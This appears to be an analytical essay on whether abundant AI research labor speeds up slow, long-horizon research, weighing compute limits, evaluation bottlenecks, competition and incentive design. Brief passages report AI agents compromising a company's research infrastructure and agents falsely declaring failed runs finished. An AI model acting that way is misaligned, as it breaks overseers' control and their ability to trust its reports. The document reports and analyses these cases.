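AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that match the best humans and work 50 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland expect that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's week of progress in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp's labor advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so they infer that AutomatedCorp should make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why adding labor would help so much less than removing it would hurt.

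The formula above provides an explanation. At an elasticity of 0.71, cutting labor fiftyfold makes research 14 times slower, but increasing it fiftyfold makes research only 3.5 times faster. The two effects are equal, at about sevenfold each, only if the elasticity is exactly 1. Greenblatt and Lifland give the similar example of a wheat field, which would produce far less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water but not much more with a hundred times as much.

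Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because it requires labor and compute to be roughly in balance today. The compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so it would be odd if the two happened to balance just now. But companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to rent, so a rough balance between those numbers wouldn't be a coincidence. Greenblatt and Lifland's argument is stronger for speed and quality, since companies can't simply pay for employees who think 50 times faster.

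A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that the scarce input may be near-frontier experiments, whose number didn't grow over those years. If so, labor and experiments could have stayed in balance. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this same question, and the thought experiment can't settle it.

Even if AutomatedCorp is 20 times as fast, compute-heavy bets might do badly there. Assuming $2 per chip-hour, the engineers' run takes about 2,300 H100-years, so either company has enough compute for at most about 4,400 runs of that size. That is roughly one run per researcher at NormalCorp and one per 46 researchers at AutomatedCorp. Nearly all the extra progress would have to come from work that needs few chips, and researchers with a compute-heavy idea would face much more competition for the same number of large runs.

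### Which ideas can researchers test at small scale?

Whitfill and Wu's second version includes a number for how far small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from tests at a thousandth of full size, they can run 1,000 useful tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. Whitfill and Wu treat this number as fixed, but it would rise if AI agents turned out to be better than people at extrapolating, and a shortage of large experiments would then matter less.

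Extrapolation works best when an idea's effect changes steadily with size. Suppose the engineers test their method at a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of full size, and it does 3%, 2% and 1% worse than the standard method. Each result alone is a reason to give up, but together they suggest that the method will break even at a tenth of full size and do 1% better at full size. The three tests cost $444,000, or about 1% of the $40 million run.

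Noise makes small gains hard to detect. If each measurement has a standard error of one percentage point, the prediction for full size has an error of about 2.2 points, so a predicted gain of 1% could easily be a loss. Repeating every test 16 times would reduce the error to about 0.55 points but raise the cost to $7.1 million. Agents could design the tests, run them and look for less noisy measurements at almost no labor cost, but they would still need a lot of compute to give a manager reason to believe the results.

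Other ideas have no effect on models below a certain level of ability. In another comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a reader asked whether researchers could have developed training on human feedback, tool use or reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Those models probably weren't capable enough to learn any of this, so however many people ran the experiments, they would have seen no improvement until someone paid for a larger model.

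The post's author had earlier suggested that a company could aim for a smaller final model, so that more of its experiments would be close to the final size. The commenter who asked about GPT-2 agreed that this was plausible. The company might give up a bit over four years' worth of algorithmic progress in exchange for much faster research. That could be a good trade, but it would rule out ideas that work only in the very largest models.

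Some of these ideas become cheaper to test as algorithms improve. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, algorithms have improved so much that training a model roughly as good as GPT-4 takes about 15,000 H100-hours, or $30,000 at $2 an hour. A manager could shelve an idea that needs a model of that ability and test it cheaply once algorithms had improved enough. But an idea that helps only the largest models of the day doesn't get cheaper to test, because those models keep growing. This would be true of the engineers' method if the model size at which it starts to help rose along with the size of the largest models.

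A shortage of compute can even help some risky research directions. Epoch AI suggests that companies with little compute have a reason to try unusual algorithms that might save a lot of it, while leading companies may stick to familiar methods because a failed bet in a very large training run is expensive. This benefit is limited to research aimed at reducing the compute needed, and a small company may still struggle to check whether the results hold at scale.

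### What happens to the chips when a project stops?

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how quickly other work takes up the compute that a restricted project gives up. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down part of its training system and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 7, it confined its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that decline.

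Security concerns stopped this work, not a lack of compute. But the case still shows that the shadow price of compute is real in practice, since researchers had other uses ready for most of the chips within a week. A slow research direction that paused for a month would probably have to get its chips back from projects already using them.

It is harder to show that a shortage of compute ended a particular project. If a team asks for GPUs and doesn't get them, its members can say they lacked compute, the manager can say the direction looked weak, and they can both be telling the truth, because doubts about a direction are also a reason to give it fewer chips. Neither account would establish whether the same manager would have continued the project if more compute had been available.

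Growth in a company's compute could help separate the two explanations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later. A direction that needed 1% of the company's chips at the end of 2024 would have needed about 0.2% at the end of 2025. If OpenAI then revived directions it had earlier turned down, a shortage of compute was probably what had stopped them. If it didn't revive them, its managers may never have believed in them, or other uses may have grown as fast as the supply of chips. Other uses have grown, since the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. To tell whether these uses displaced slow directions, an outsider would need a list of the requests that managers turned down and the experiments that got the chips instead.

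## How much does slow or costly evaluation matter?

A manager with enough chips to pursue a slow research direction still has to find out whether it is working. Besides using compute, evaluation can hold up that decision in three ways. Results may take years to arrive, as with the forester's trees. They may arrive quickly but need scarce experts to judge them. Or researchers may have no test they trust, so even an expert with plenty of time can't tell whether the direction is succeeding.

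Extra labor saves little time when most of a project is spent waiting for the outcome. Suppose a project takes ten months of work, followed by a nine-year wait for the outcome. If AI agents cut the work to one month, the project takes 109 months instead of 118, which saves only about 8%.

If the project instead takes an expert a week to evaluate once it is finished, an expert who works 50 weeks a year can evaluate 50 projects a year, however fast agents produce them. If agents produce 500 a year, the expert must leave 450 unevaluated or spend only half a day on each of the 500.

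If nobody has a trusted test, agents can produce ten times as many results without anyone learning which directions to continue. In that case, their labor may be most useful for inventing one.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematicians can avoid most of these problems by writing a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematics therefore gives some idea of what abundant labor can do when evaluation doesn't limit it.

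On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can, in which a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force reaches unlimited speeds in a finite time.

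A group of about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years, and probably less, because some agents joined after working on other problems. Another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that all the text the agents wrote, on all the problems OpenAI tried, would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes took about 43% of that text, so its share would be roughly $6.5 million.

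Credit for the solution is disputed. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic allege OpenAI took advantage of leaked details of their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before its public release.

The result is mixed evidence about sustained effort. It shows that agents can do an enormous amount of work in a few days, as they might with the geometry project. But because the work took only days, no manager had to defend it through a year without results.

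The effort also depended on early signs of success. OpenAI started it after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and first assigned agents to all the open ones, along with some easier problems. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that these equations can break down too, even with no outside force. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler result to build on.

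About 5,000 agent-hours on Euler, less than 1% of the upper limit for Navier–Stokes, determined where most of the later effort went. The Euler result was an unusually good intermediate signal because the two problems are closely related and the answer came within days. But it also drew agents away from problems that had produced no such signal.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic are better examples of persistence. By early September they had a result on the Euler equations with an outside force. On November 20, according to Tao, they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, and a computer can check both proofs. They therefore worked on the subject for at least two and a half months and continued after OpenAI had solved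 the prize problem. But people did part of this work, so it doesn't show that AI agents would have persisted alone.

Neither case includes the hardest part of a long-horizon bet. Navier–Stokes was already famous, so nobody had to persuade a funder that it mattered, and everyone knew that a correct proof would count as success. A mathematician who wants to spend five years developing new definitions has to persuade funders that the work matters, and has no agreed test of success. Lean can check whether theorems follow from the definitions, but not whether the definitions are worth having.

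Famous successes are also weak evidence of how often such efforts fail. More than half of the text OpenAI's agents wrote was about other problems, and OpenAI's announcement describes the agents solving only one of these, Euler.

### Cancer drugs, where results take years

To win approval for a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. This takes more time when patients would have lived for many years anyway. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, describe two prostate cancer trials. A private company funded one, which enrolled patients whose cancer had spread and took 3 years. The US government's National Cancer Institute funded the other, which enrolled patients with localized cancer and took 18 years.

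Patents give companies a reason to avoid slow trials. A US patent expires 20 years after the company applies for it, and drug companies usually apply when they discover a drug. A drug that then spends 18 years in a trial has at most two years of protected sales.

Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patient survival records. They compared 201 groups of patients, most of them defined by a type and stage of cancer, and used each group's five-year survival rate as a proxy for how long a trial would take. Groups with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients made little difference. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, about 6,000 for localized cancers, and about 500 for prevention.

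Delay is one possible explanation, but early cancers might also be scientifically harder to treat, or there might be less demand for drugs against them. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at blood cancers, where researchers can often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that regulators accept in place of survival. Doctors can tell from blood cell counts and bone marrow whether a leukemia is in remission, without waiting to see how long the patient lives. In the study's sample, 92% of approvals for blood cancer drugs relied on surrogates, compared with 53% for other cancers.

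Among blood cancers, higher survival was not associated with fewer trials. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers. The difference almost disappeared for patients with very poor survival, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time. This makes it less likely that blood cancers had more trials simply because they are easier to study.

The comparison still can't rule out every other cause. For example, surgeons can often remove a localized tumor but not a leukemia, so patients with other early cancers might need new drugs less. A comparison at very poor survival rates wouldn't reveal this.

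Even if delay reduces the number of trials, companies may be right to prefer faster ones, since society also benefits from getting a treatment sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private funding. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Among trials with known funders, essentially all that lasted more than 20 years were publicly funded.

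This suggests that companies avoid slow trials more than they should, although funding information was missing for about half the trials. Budish and colleagues also can't say how much of the gap comes from patents and how much from impatient managers.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* estimates that if trials for other cancers had been as fast as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. It values those years at $89 billion (95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion). Not all of this loss comes from bad decisions by companies, because faster trials would be valuable even if every company already chose well.

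Agents could speed up the work in a trial, such as writing the plan, finding patients and analyzing the data. Budish and colleagues estimate that cutting a year from the delay increases research investment by 7 to 23%. That is a worthwhile gain, but an 18-year trial would still take 17 years, and a good surrogate endpoint could save much more time.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people who point to clinical trials as a bottleneck too often don't ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could speed up drug testing. If so, the time a trial takes today is a poor guide to how long evaluation must take in the future.

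### More work for the same reviewers

The best data on what happens when AI produces more than experts can judge comes from software, where companies record every review. A developer submits a change to shared code as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it goes in. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year.

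He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used data on 802 developers at one company. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total output rose 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as much to review.

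The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Since there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number with such a comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The average reviewer therefore did about as much careful reviewing as before, and AI reviewers and quick approvals covered most of the increase in pull requests.

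The company didn't obviously suffer from this. Developers were no more likely to reverse a change afterward, for example. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss some defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

A research laboratory with overloaded reviewers might get a different result from the software company, depending on what it does with work that nobody reads carefully. The company accepted most of that work. A funder that renews projects unless a reviewer objects would also keep its slow directions, including many bad ones, while one that renews only projects a reviewer supports would drop most of them, including the good ones.

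Judging the code is only one step between writing software and having people use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows its estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, the last of which is agents that work on their own.

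| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Most had more new apps than before, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

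They attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between one stage's output and human effort at the next is 0.25. If we put this value into the earlier formula for labor and compute, replacing compute with human effort, even unlimited first-stage output would raise final output by only 26%. This ceiling could rise if AI took over more of the later stages.

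Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software. In other fields too, though, a large increase at one stage probably achieves little if people at the next stage can't keep up. The code that AI researchers write shows signs of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 AI organizations. Another person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than AI itself. In open-source software more generally, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people write with AI get no explicit review.

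Judging a research direction is also harder than reviewing code. A software company can run automated tests and usually hears from users within weeks, while someone judging a slow direction has to guess whether a result that doesn't exist yet would be worth having. But a research direction might need a full review only once a year, so ten experts could carefully review a hundred slow directions if they didn't also have to read the results of ten thousand quick probes.

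### Research without a trusted test

Some research, including parts of AI alignment, has no test that researchers trust. Kapoor and colleagues think there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Some of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and additional credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

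The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and got similar results when they repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, but newer models may do better.

The agents started well by proposing directions much like those the human authors had taken. They then tested these ideas on small datasets that they had selected by hand or made up, and concluded that the ideas were wrong. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. This looks a lot like premature abandonment, since the human authors worked on similar ideas for months and produced papers they thought worth submitting. The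 agents had enough time and money to continue, but stopped because they relied on weak tests.

The experiment covers only two questions at one point in time, so it doesn't show that the gap between AI's abilities on verifiable tasks and on open-ended work is growing. METR observed that recent models are close to designing useful evaluations, which suggests that AI is improving at open-ended work too, although it may be improving faster at verifiable tasks.

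The experiment also shows how much time and expertise careful judgment takes. Each review took days and needed someone who already knew the question well, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Conference reviews take less work but are unreliable. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. NeurIPS would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted if it had repeated the process.

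Unreliable reviews do more damage to slow research directions, which have to pass more reviews. Suppose each annual review has a 25% chance of ending a good direction by mistake. A good direction then has a 75% chance of surviving one review but only a 32% chance of surviving four. If agents made it affordable to get several independent opinions at each review, slow directions would gain the most, provided the opinions didn't all share the same mistake.

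### Can AI labor produce better early signals?

A good intermediate signal would help with all three problems because it would arrive before the final result, take less expert time to judge, and give researchers something to test. Such signals have been valuable in heart disease. Budish and colleagues point out that companies won approval for almost all the major heart drugs by showing that the drugs lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, not that patients lived longer.

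Researchers had first learned to use those measurements from the Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades with US government funding. A single company would have had little reason to pay for it, since every competitor could use the findings. The early signal that later sped up heart research therefore came from a long-horizon bet.

AI agents could propose thousands of possible signals at almost no cost, but someone still has to find out which ones predict success. In the earlier example, one in ten of the funder's directions succeeds. If cheap labor has halved the cost of finishing a direction to $2 million, the funder would have to spend $600 million finishing about 300 directions to check a signal against 30 successful ones. Even then, an estimate of how often successful directions show the signal would typically be off by up to 9 percentage points.

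Agents can help much more where outcomes already exist, as in old medical records or the archives of finished projects, because they can test many signals without waiting for new results. But if they tested 1,000 useless signals at a 5% significance level, about 50 would pass by luck. Testing those 50 against a second set of outcomes would remove most of them, so even this approach needs many finished projects.

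Agents could also judge research. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers noticed many of the problems that the human experts later raised, and they never recommended accepting either paper. This is encouraging, but both papers were bad, so it doesn't show that the reviewers would recognize a good one. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated papers by AI agents as good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop, but nobody had checked how the reviewers' scores compared with human decisions.

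An agent's own report on its progress is a much worse signal. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study of ten AI models in which agents declared the job finished at the end of about three-quarters of their failed runs (641 of 849). Even if agents also declared the job finished after every successful run, that declaration would raise the estimated chance of success from 10% to only about 13%.

### How a poor signal can make things worse

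An imperfect test can be worse than none. Suppose a funder can finish 100 research directions at $2 million each, and ten of them will succeed, each worth $30 million. Finishing all 100 yields a profit of $100 million. Now suppose agents offer a free early test that 50% of the good directions and 40% of the bad ones pass. If the funder drops every direction that fails, it loses five good directions and its profit falls to $68 million.

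The test is somewhat informative, since good directions are more likely to pass. But about 8.5% of the directions that fail are also good, which makes each failed direction worth about $2.5 million on average, more than the $2 million it costs to finish. So the funder would do better to ignore the test. But a manager who has to justify the budget may find it hard to keep paying for a direction that failed it.

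The table compares this poor test with two better ones. The strong test passes 90% of good directions and 20% of bad ones. The last row assumes that two of the ten good directions are slow, and that the strong test passes only 10% of slow good directions.

| Test | Good directions kept | Bad directions kept | Profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Poor | 5 | 36 | 68 |
| Strong | 9 | 18 | 216 |
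| Strong, but not for slow directions | 7.4 | 18 | 171 |

The test in the last row is the most worrying for long-horizon bets because the funder has good reason to use it. It raises profit by $71 million and passes 74% of good directions overall, so it would look reliable in the funder's records, but it eliminates 90% of the good slow directions. The funder would notice this only by checking slow directions separately, which requires finishing some that failed the test.

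## Do competition and fast progress shorten research horizons?

A funder who could recognize every good slow research direction might still drop some, because a rival might finish a quicker project and take most of the reward, or because next year's AI agents might do the same work for a quarter of the price. Both reasons can remain when labor is nearly free, and cheap labor sometimes strengthens them.

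### Racing for the quick project

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that companies race to make easy but less valuable discoveries. They also find an opposite bias toward difficult inventions that let a company keep more of the value it creates, so competition doesn't always favor quick work.

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, illustrate the race with a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. The vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first, and the drug 6. Either loses half its value if it comes second, because fewer people still need it. The total value is 10 + 3 = 13 if the vaccine is invented first and 6 + 5 = 11 if the drug is.

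Suppose that one company working alone would take ten years on average to invent the vaccine and five to invent the drug, and that nobody minds waiting. With two companies, each expects to earn 6.5 if both start with the vaccine. A company that switched to the drug would expect to earn about 6.2, so neither switches.

With ten companies, each expects 1.30 if they all start with the vaccine, but a company that switched to the drug would expect 1.43. It would have an 18% chance of finishing the drug before anyone finished the vaccine, compared with a 10% chance of finishing the vaccine first. Its success would make the vaccine less valuable, but most of that loss would fall on the other nine companies. If all ten switch to the drug, the quicker project, each expects only 1.10, even though none of them is impatient or mistaken about its value.

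Cheap labor makes this worse by bringing in more companies. If a research program costs 5 to set up, only two companies can expect to cover that cost. If agents reduce the cost to 1, eleven can, and they all start with the drug. Bryan and colleagues mention machine learning for drug discovery as a development that could attract entrants this way.

The vaccine might still arrive earlier than before. Two companies working on it would need five years on average, while eleven would finish the drug in about five months and the vaccine eleven months after that. But this assumes that eleven companies work eleven times as fast as one, which wouldn't be true of a project like breeding the enzyme, where eighty rounds have to be done in sequence. It also assumes that the companies go back to the vaccine. Bryan and colleagues point out that they may not if another project now offers a better return,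 and cheap agents could supply a steady stream of such projects.

Cheap labor can also remove the incentive to switch projects. In this example, it does so if agents speed up work on the vaccine at least 20% more than work on the drug, because a year spent on the vaccine then has at least as high an expected payoff. This could happen when the slow project is more labor-intensive. Cheap labor also attracts few new competitors to projects that need a lot of compute, such as $40 million training runs, whereas it would let almost anyone compete to write computer-checked geometry. Racing could therefore increase most in the labor-heavy fields where long bets become much cheaper.

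To see how much such distortions matter, Bryan and colleagues studied drug companies' choices in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines if someone had chosen projects to benefit society as a whole. Only about a tenth of that gap would have remained if companies had earned the full social value of their inventions. Most of the gap therefore arose because companies could not collect enough of a vaccine's benefits, which can happen without any race.

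Larger rewards for the whole field would attract more competitors and could make the race worse. Bryan and colleagues instead suggest subsidizing the slow project specifically, promising in advance to buy the result, or letting companies do the research together.

### Crowding into popular problems

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) studies a different kind of waste, in which too many researchers work on the problem with the best returns. For example, twenty researchers might choose between two problems, one worth 10 and the other worth 5. Each of the first ten researchers on a problem adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving it, and any others add nothing. If ten worked on each, they would solve both, for a total value of 15.

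If all twenty researchers choose the more valuable problem, each expects a twentieth of 10, or 0.5. A researcher who moved to the other problem would have a 10% chance of earning 5, which is also worth 0.5. Nobody gains by moving, so the group can get stuck with a total payoff of 10.

Ten more researchers would solve this, because they could take the neglected problem and each expect the same 0.5 as each of the twenty on the popular one. Cheap agents might likewise take up slow directions once popular directions have so many agents that another one adds little.

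But Hopenhayn and Squintani's argument applies to any fixed research input, and compute may be fixed even when labor isn't. If competing companies own twenty units of compute and each problem can use only ten, they may put all twenty into the same popular problem, even if their agents work for free. A single company could avoid this by assigning its own agents and chips to different problems, but it can't control where its competitors assign theirs.

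Hopenhayn and Squintani also find that competing researchers tackle good problems too soon. In their example, two researchers have two periods to work on problems worth 3 and 1. One researcher has a 37.5% chance of solving a problem in a period, and two working on the same one have a 50% chance between them. The total expected value is 2.55 if they start on different problems and 2.50 if they both start on the larger one. Each still prefers to start on the larger problem, because leaving it for later mostly benefits the other researcher. The loss is small here, but they calculate that with many problems, the best allocation could produce up to about 20% more value than competition does.

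This gives an economic reason for Tao's worry about people using up good open problems. Patents don't help, because they reward solutions but give nobody a claim on an unsolved problem.

Companies in a race may also hide their progress. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage companies from disclosing intermediate breakthroughs, which slows innovation. Secrecy could especially harm long-horizon bets, since another company's intermediate breakthrough may be the only sign that a direction is worth continuing.

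It is hard to tell how much AI companies neglect slow research for these reasons. Epoch AI's estimates separate OpenAI's final training runs from the rest of its research and development compute, but the rest covers both experiments for the next product and ideas that might take ten years. It would be more useful to know what share of its chips a company assigned to projects with no planned release, before and after a competitor launched a better model. Even a sharp drop in that share wouldn't prove neglect, because the company might have learned from the competitor's model which directions work.

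### Rewards for early success

A company's own rules can discourage slow work even when it has no rivals. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an employee who works for two periods and can use a familiar method or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but an early success makes it look better than the familiar one.

For example, suppose the familiar method succeeds 60% of the time, while the new one has a 45% chance of always working and a 55% chance of never working. An employee who tries the new method and fails can return to the familiar one in the second period. Trying the new method first produces 1.23 successes on average, compared with 1.20 for using the familiar one twice, so the company should want the employee to try it. The table shows what the employee expects to earn if each rewarded success pays 1.

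| What the company rewards | Familiar method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Every success, with dismissal after an early failure | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Early success only | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Late success only | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Manso's full model also includes the effort each method takes and the possibility that the employee does nothing. To encourage the new method, the best contract pays nothing for an early success by itself. An employee who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is very risky, the company may even pay for an early failure, because failure is a better sign than success that the employee tried something new. The company has to commit to these terms in advance, and sometimes no series of short contracts can replace them.

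*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested this idea in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. They started with a letter from the previous manager that recommended a decent strategy in the business district. The best strategy was to move to the school district and change the recipe and price.

In Ederer and Manso's experiment, 40% of participants who earned half the profits from all 20 periods ended in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 80% of those who earned half the profits from only the last 10 periods. When Ederer and Manso kept this last scheme but threatened to end the experiment early if profits were low in the first 10 periods, the figure fell to 45%. Promising a payment to anyone whose experiment ended early raised it to 65%. These results show that early rewards and the threat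 of termination can stop people from exploring. However, sessions lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average, so the results are weak evidence of how strong these effects would be over years of research.

Delayed rewards may not always be best. Wu (2026) studies a researcher who can't tell whether a failure means the idea is bad or the problem is hard. The best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. Wu finds that an employer who can commit to a contract tends to provide stronger incentives early on, although learning can counteract this.

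### Do these incentives apply to AI agents?

Manso notes that if the employee loses nothing by using either method, the employee and the company have no conflict of interest, and the company only has to work out which method to try. AI agents seem close to this case, since they have no careers to protect.

But training can bring the same problem back. Si and colleagues trained a model with a reward that led it to propose safe, simple ideas, much as paying an employee only for early success discourages risky work.

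The people directing the agents still have careers and budgets to protect. Manso cites a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal in which most financial executives would turn down a profitable project to avoid missing the quarter's earnings forecast. He also cites Seru's evidence that managers in conglomerates are reluctant to invest in novel projects because headquarters might move their resources elsewhere. A research manager who could lose chips to another team next month has a similar reason to ask agents for quick results.

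Free AI labor could help such a manager, because agents could produce enough small successes to satisfy reviewers while a slow project continued. But reviewers might come to expect more, and a manager with a thousand agents may find it harder to explain a quarter without results than a manager with five employees would.

### When does it pay to wait?

Rapid progress gives managers another reason to put off slow research, because better tools may soon make the same work much cheaper. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) analyzes this problem for starships, whose travelers may keep postponing departure because they expect a faster ship to overtake them.

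The website Centauri Dreams gives Kennedy's example of a trip to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. At 150 kilometers per second, the trip would take 12,000 years. If speeds double every 100 years, a ship that leaves in 690 years would take only about 100 years and arrive more than 11,000 years before one that leaves today.

Kennedy's main result is that waiting eventually stops getting travelers there sooner. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his estimate that the best time to leave is in about 635 years, when the trip would take 145 years. After that, waiting another year shortens the trip by less than a year, so ships that leave later also arrive later. If travel speed doubles at regular intervals, this point comes when the trip takes about 1.44 times that interval.

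Leaving now may be best for short trips. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) considers light sails, thin sheets pushed by light, that could reach the Alpha Centauri system in 20 years. At the growth rate in Kennedy's example, waiting a year would shorten that trip by less than two months.

Unlike a starship, which must keep the engine it left with, a laboratory can switch to better agents partway through a project. Starting early therefore rarely makes research finish later, though it can make the research much more expensive.

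Suppose the price of AI labor halves every six months. If the labor for a program costs 100 now, it will cost 25 in a year, so waiting a year is worthwhile if the delay loses less than 75 in value. Waiting a second year saves only another 18.75, and a third saves less than 5. If each year of delay loses 20 in value, the manager should wait one year and then start.

Prices may not fall that fast. Newer chips alone recently brought a gain of about 43% in a year, which would save 43 in this example, although better models could save more. Waiting also helps much less when labor is a small part of the cost. If the program spends 10 on labor and 90 on compute, and the price of compute doesn't change, waiting a year saves only 7.5.

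The savings from waiting also depend on somebody else improving the tools. A reader of Centauri Dreams described running a calculation for a year on a $100,000 computer in 1982 that a $400 home computer could later do in under two hours. But the reader pointed out that if everyone had waited for the better machine, sales of the older ones, which paid for progress, would have collapsed. A small funder can safely ignore this, but a large AI company may not be able to if the research it postpones would have made the next agents cheaper.

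Waiting saves less once a project is under way. If rebuilding the team would cost 60, pausing for a year saves only 15, even before counting the cost of the delay. Agents that keep good records would make a restart cheaper, but a manager who pauses a project to wait for better agents can use the same excuse again next year. If the manager decides in advance at what price to restart, the pause is less likely to become premature abandonment.

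Competition strengthens the case for waiting. If a company pays 100 for labor this year, a rival may be able to do the same work next year for 25. The early company then has to earn back the extra 75 from its one-year head start, or gain something the rival can't buy later, such as a year of data.

### What should start now?

Some work takes just as long however cheap labor becomes. If the forester waited a year for cheaper labor, the answer would come a year later, and no future agent could take the soil measurements missed during that year.

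Many programs combine work of this kind with work that can wait. Suppose a study needs ten years of measurements, which cost 2 a year, followed by 100 units of labor to analyze them. The team should start collecting data now and leave most of the analysis until the end. Even if labor prices stopped falling after two years, the analysis would cost only 6.25 by then. A little early analysis would still be worth paying for, because a team that finds out in year nine that it measured the wrong thing can't repeat the first eight years.

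In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that specific research on reducing existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term future, is often worth more later, when people know more about the danger and have better tools. He thinks research done now could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research later, because it might address the wrong risk or somebody else might have done it anyway.

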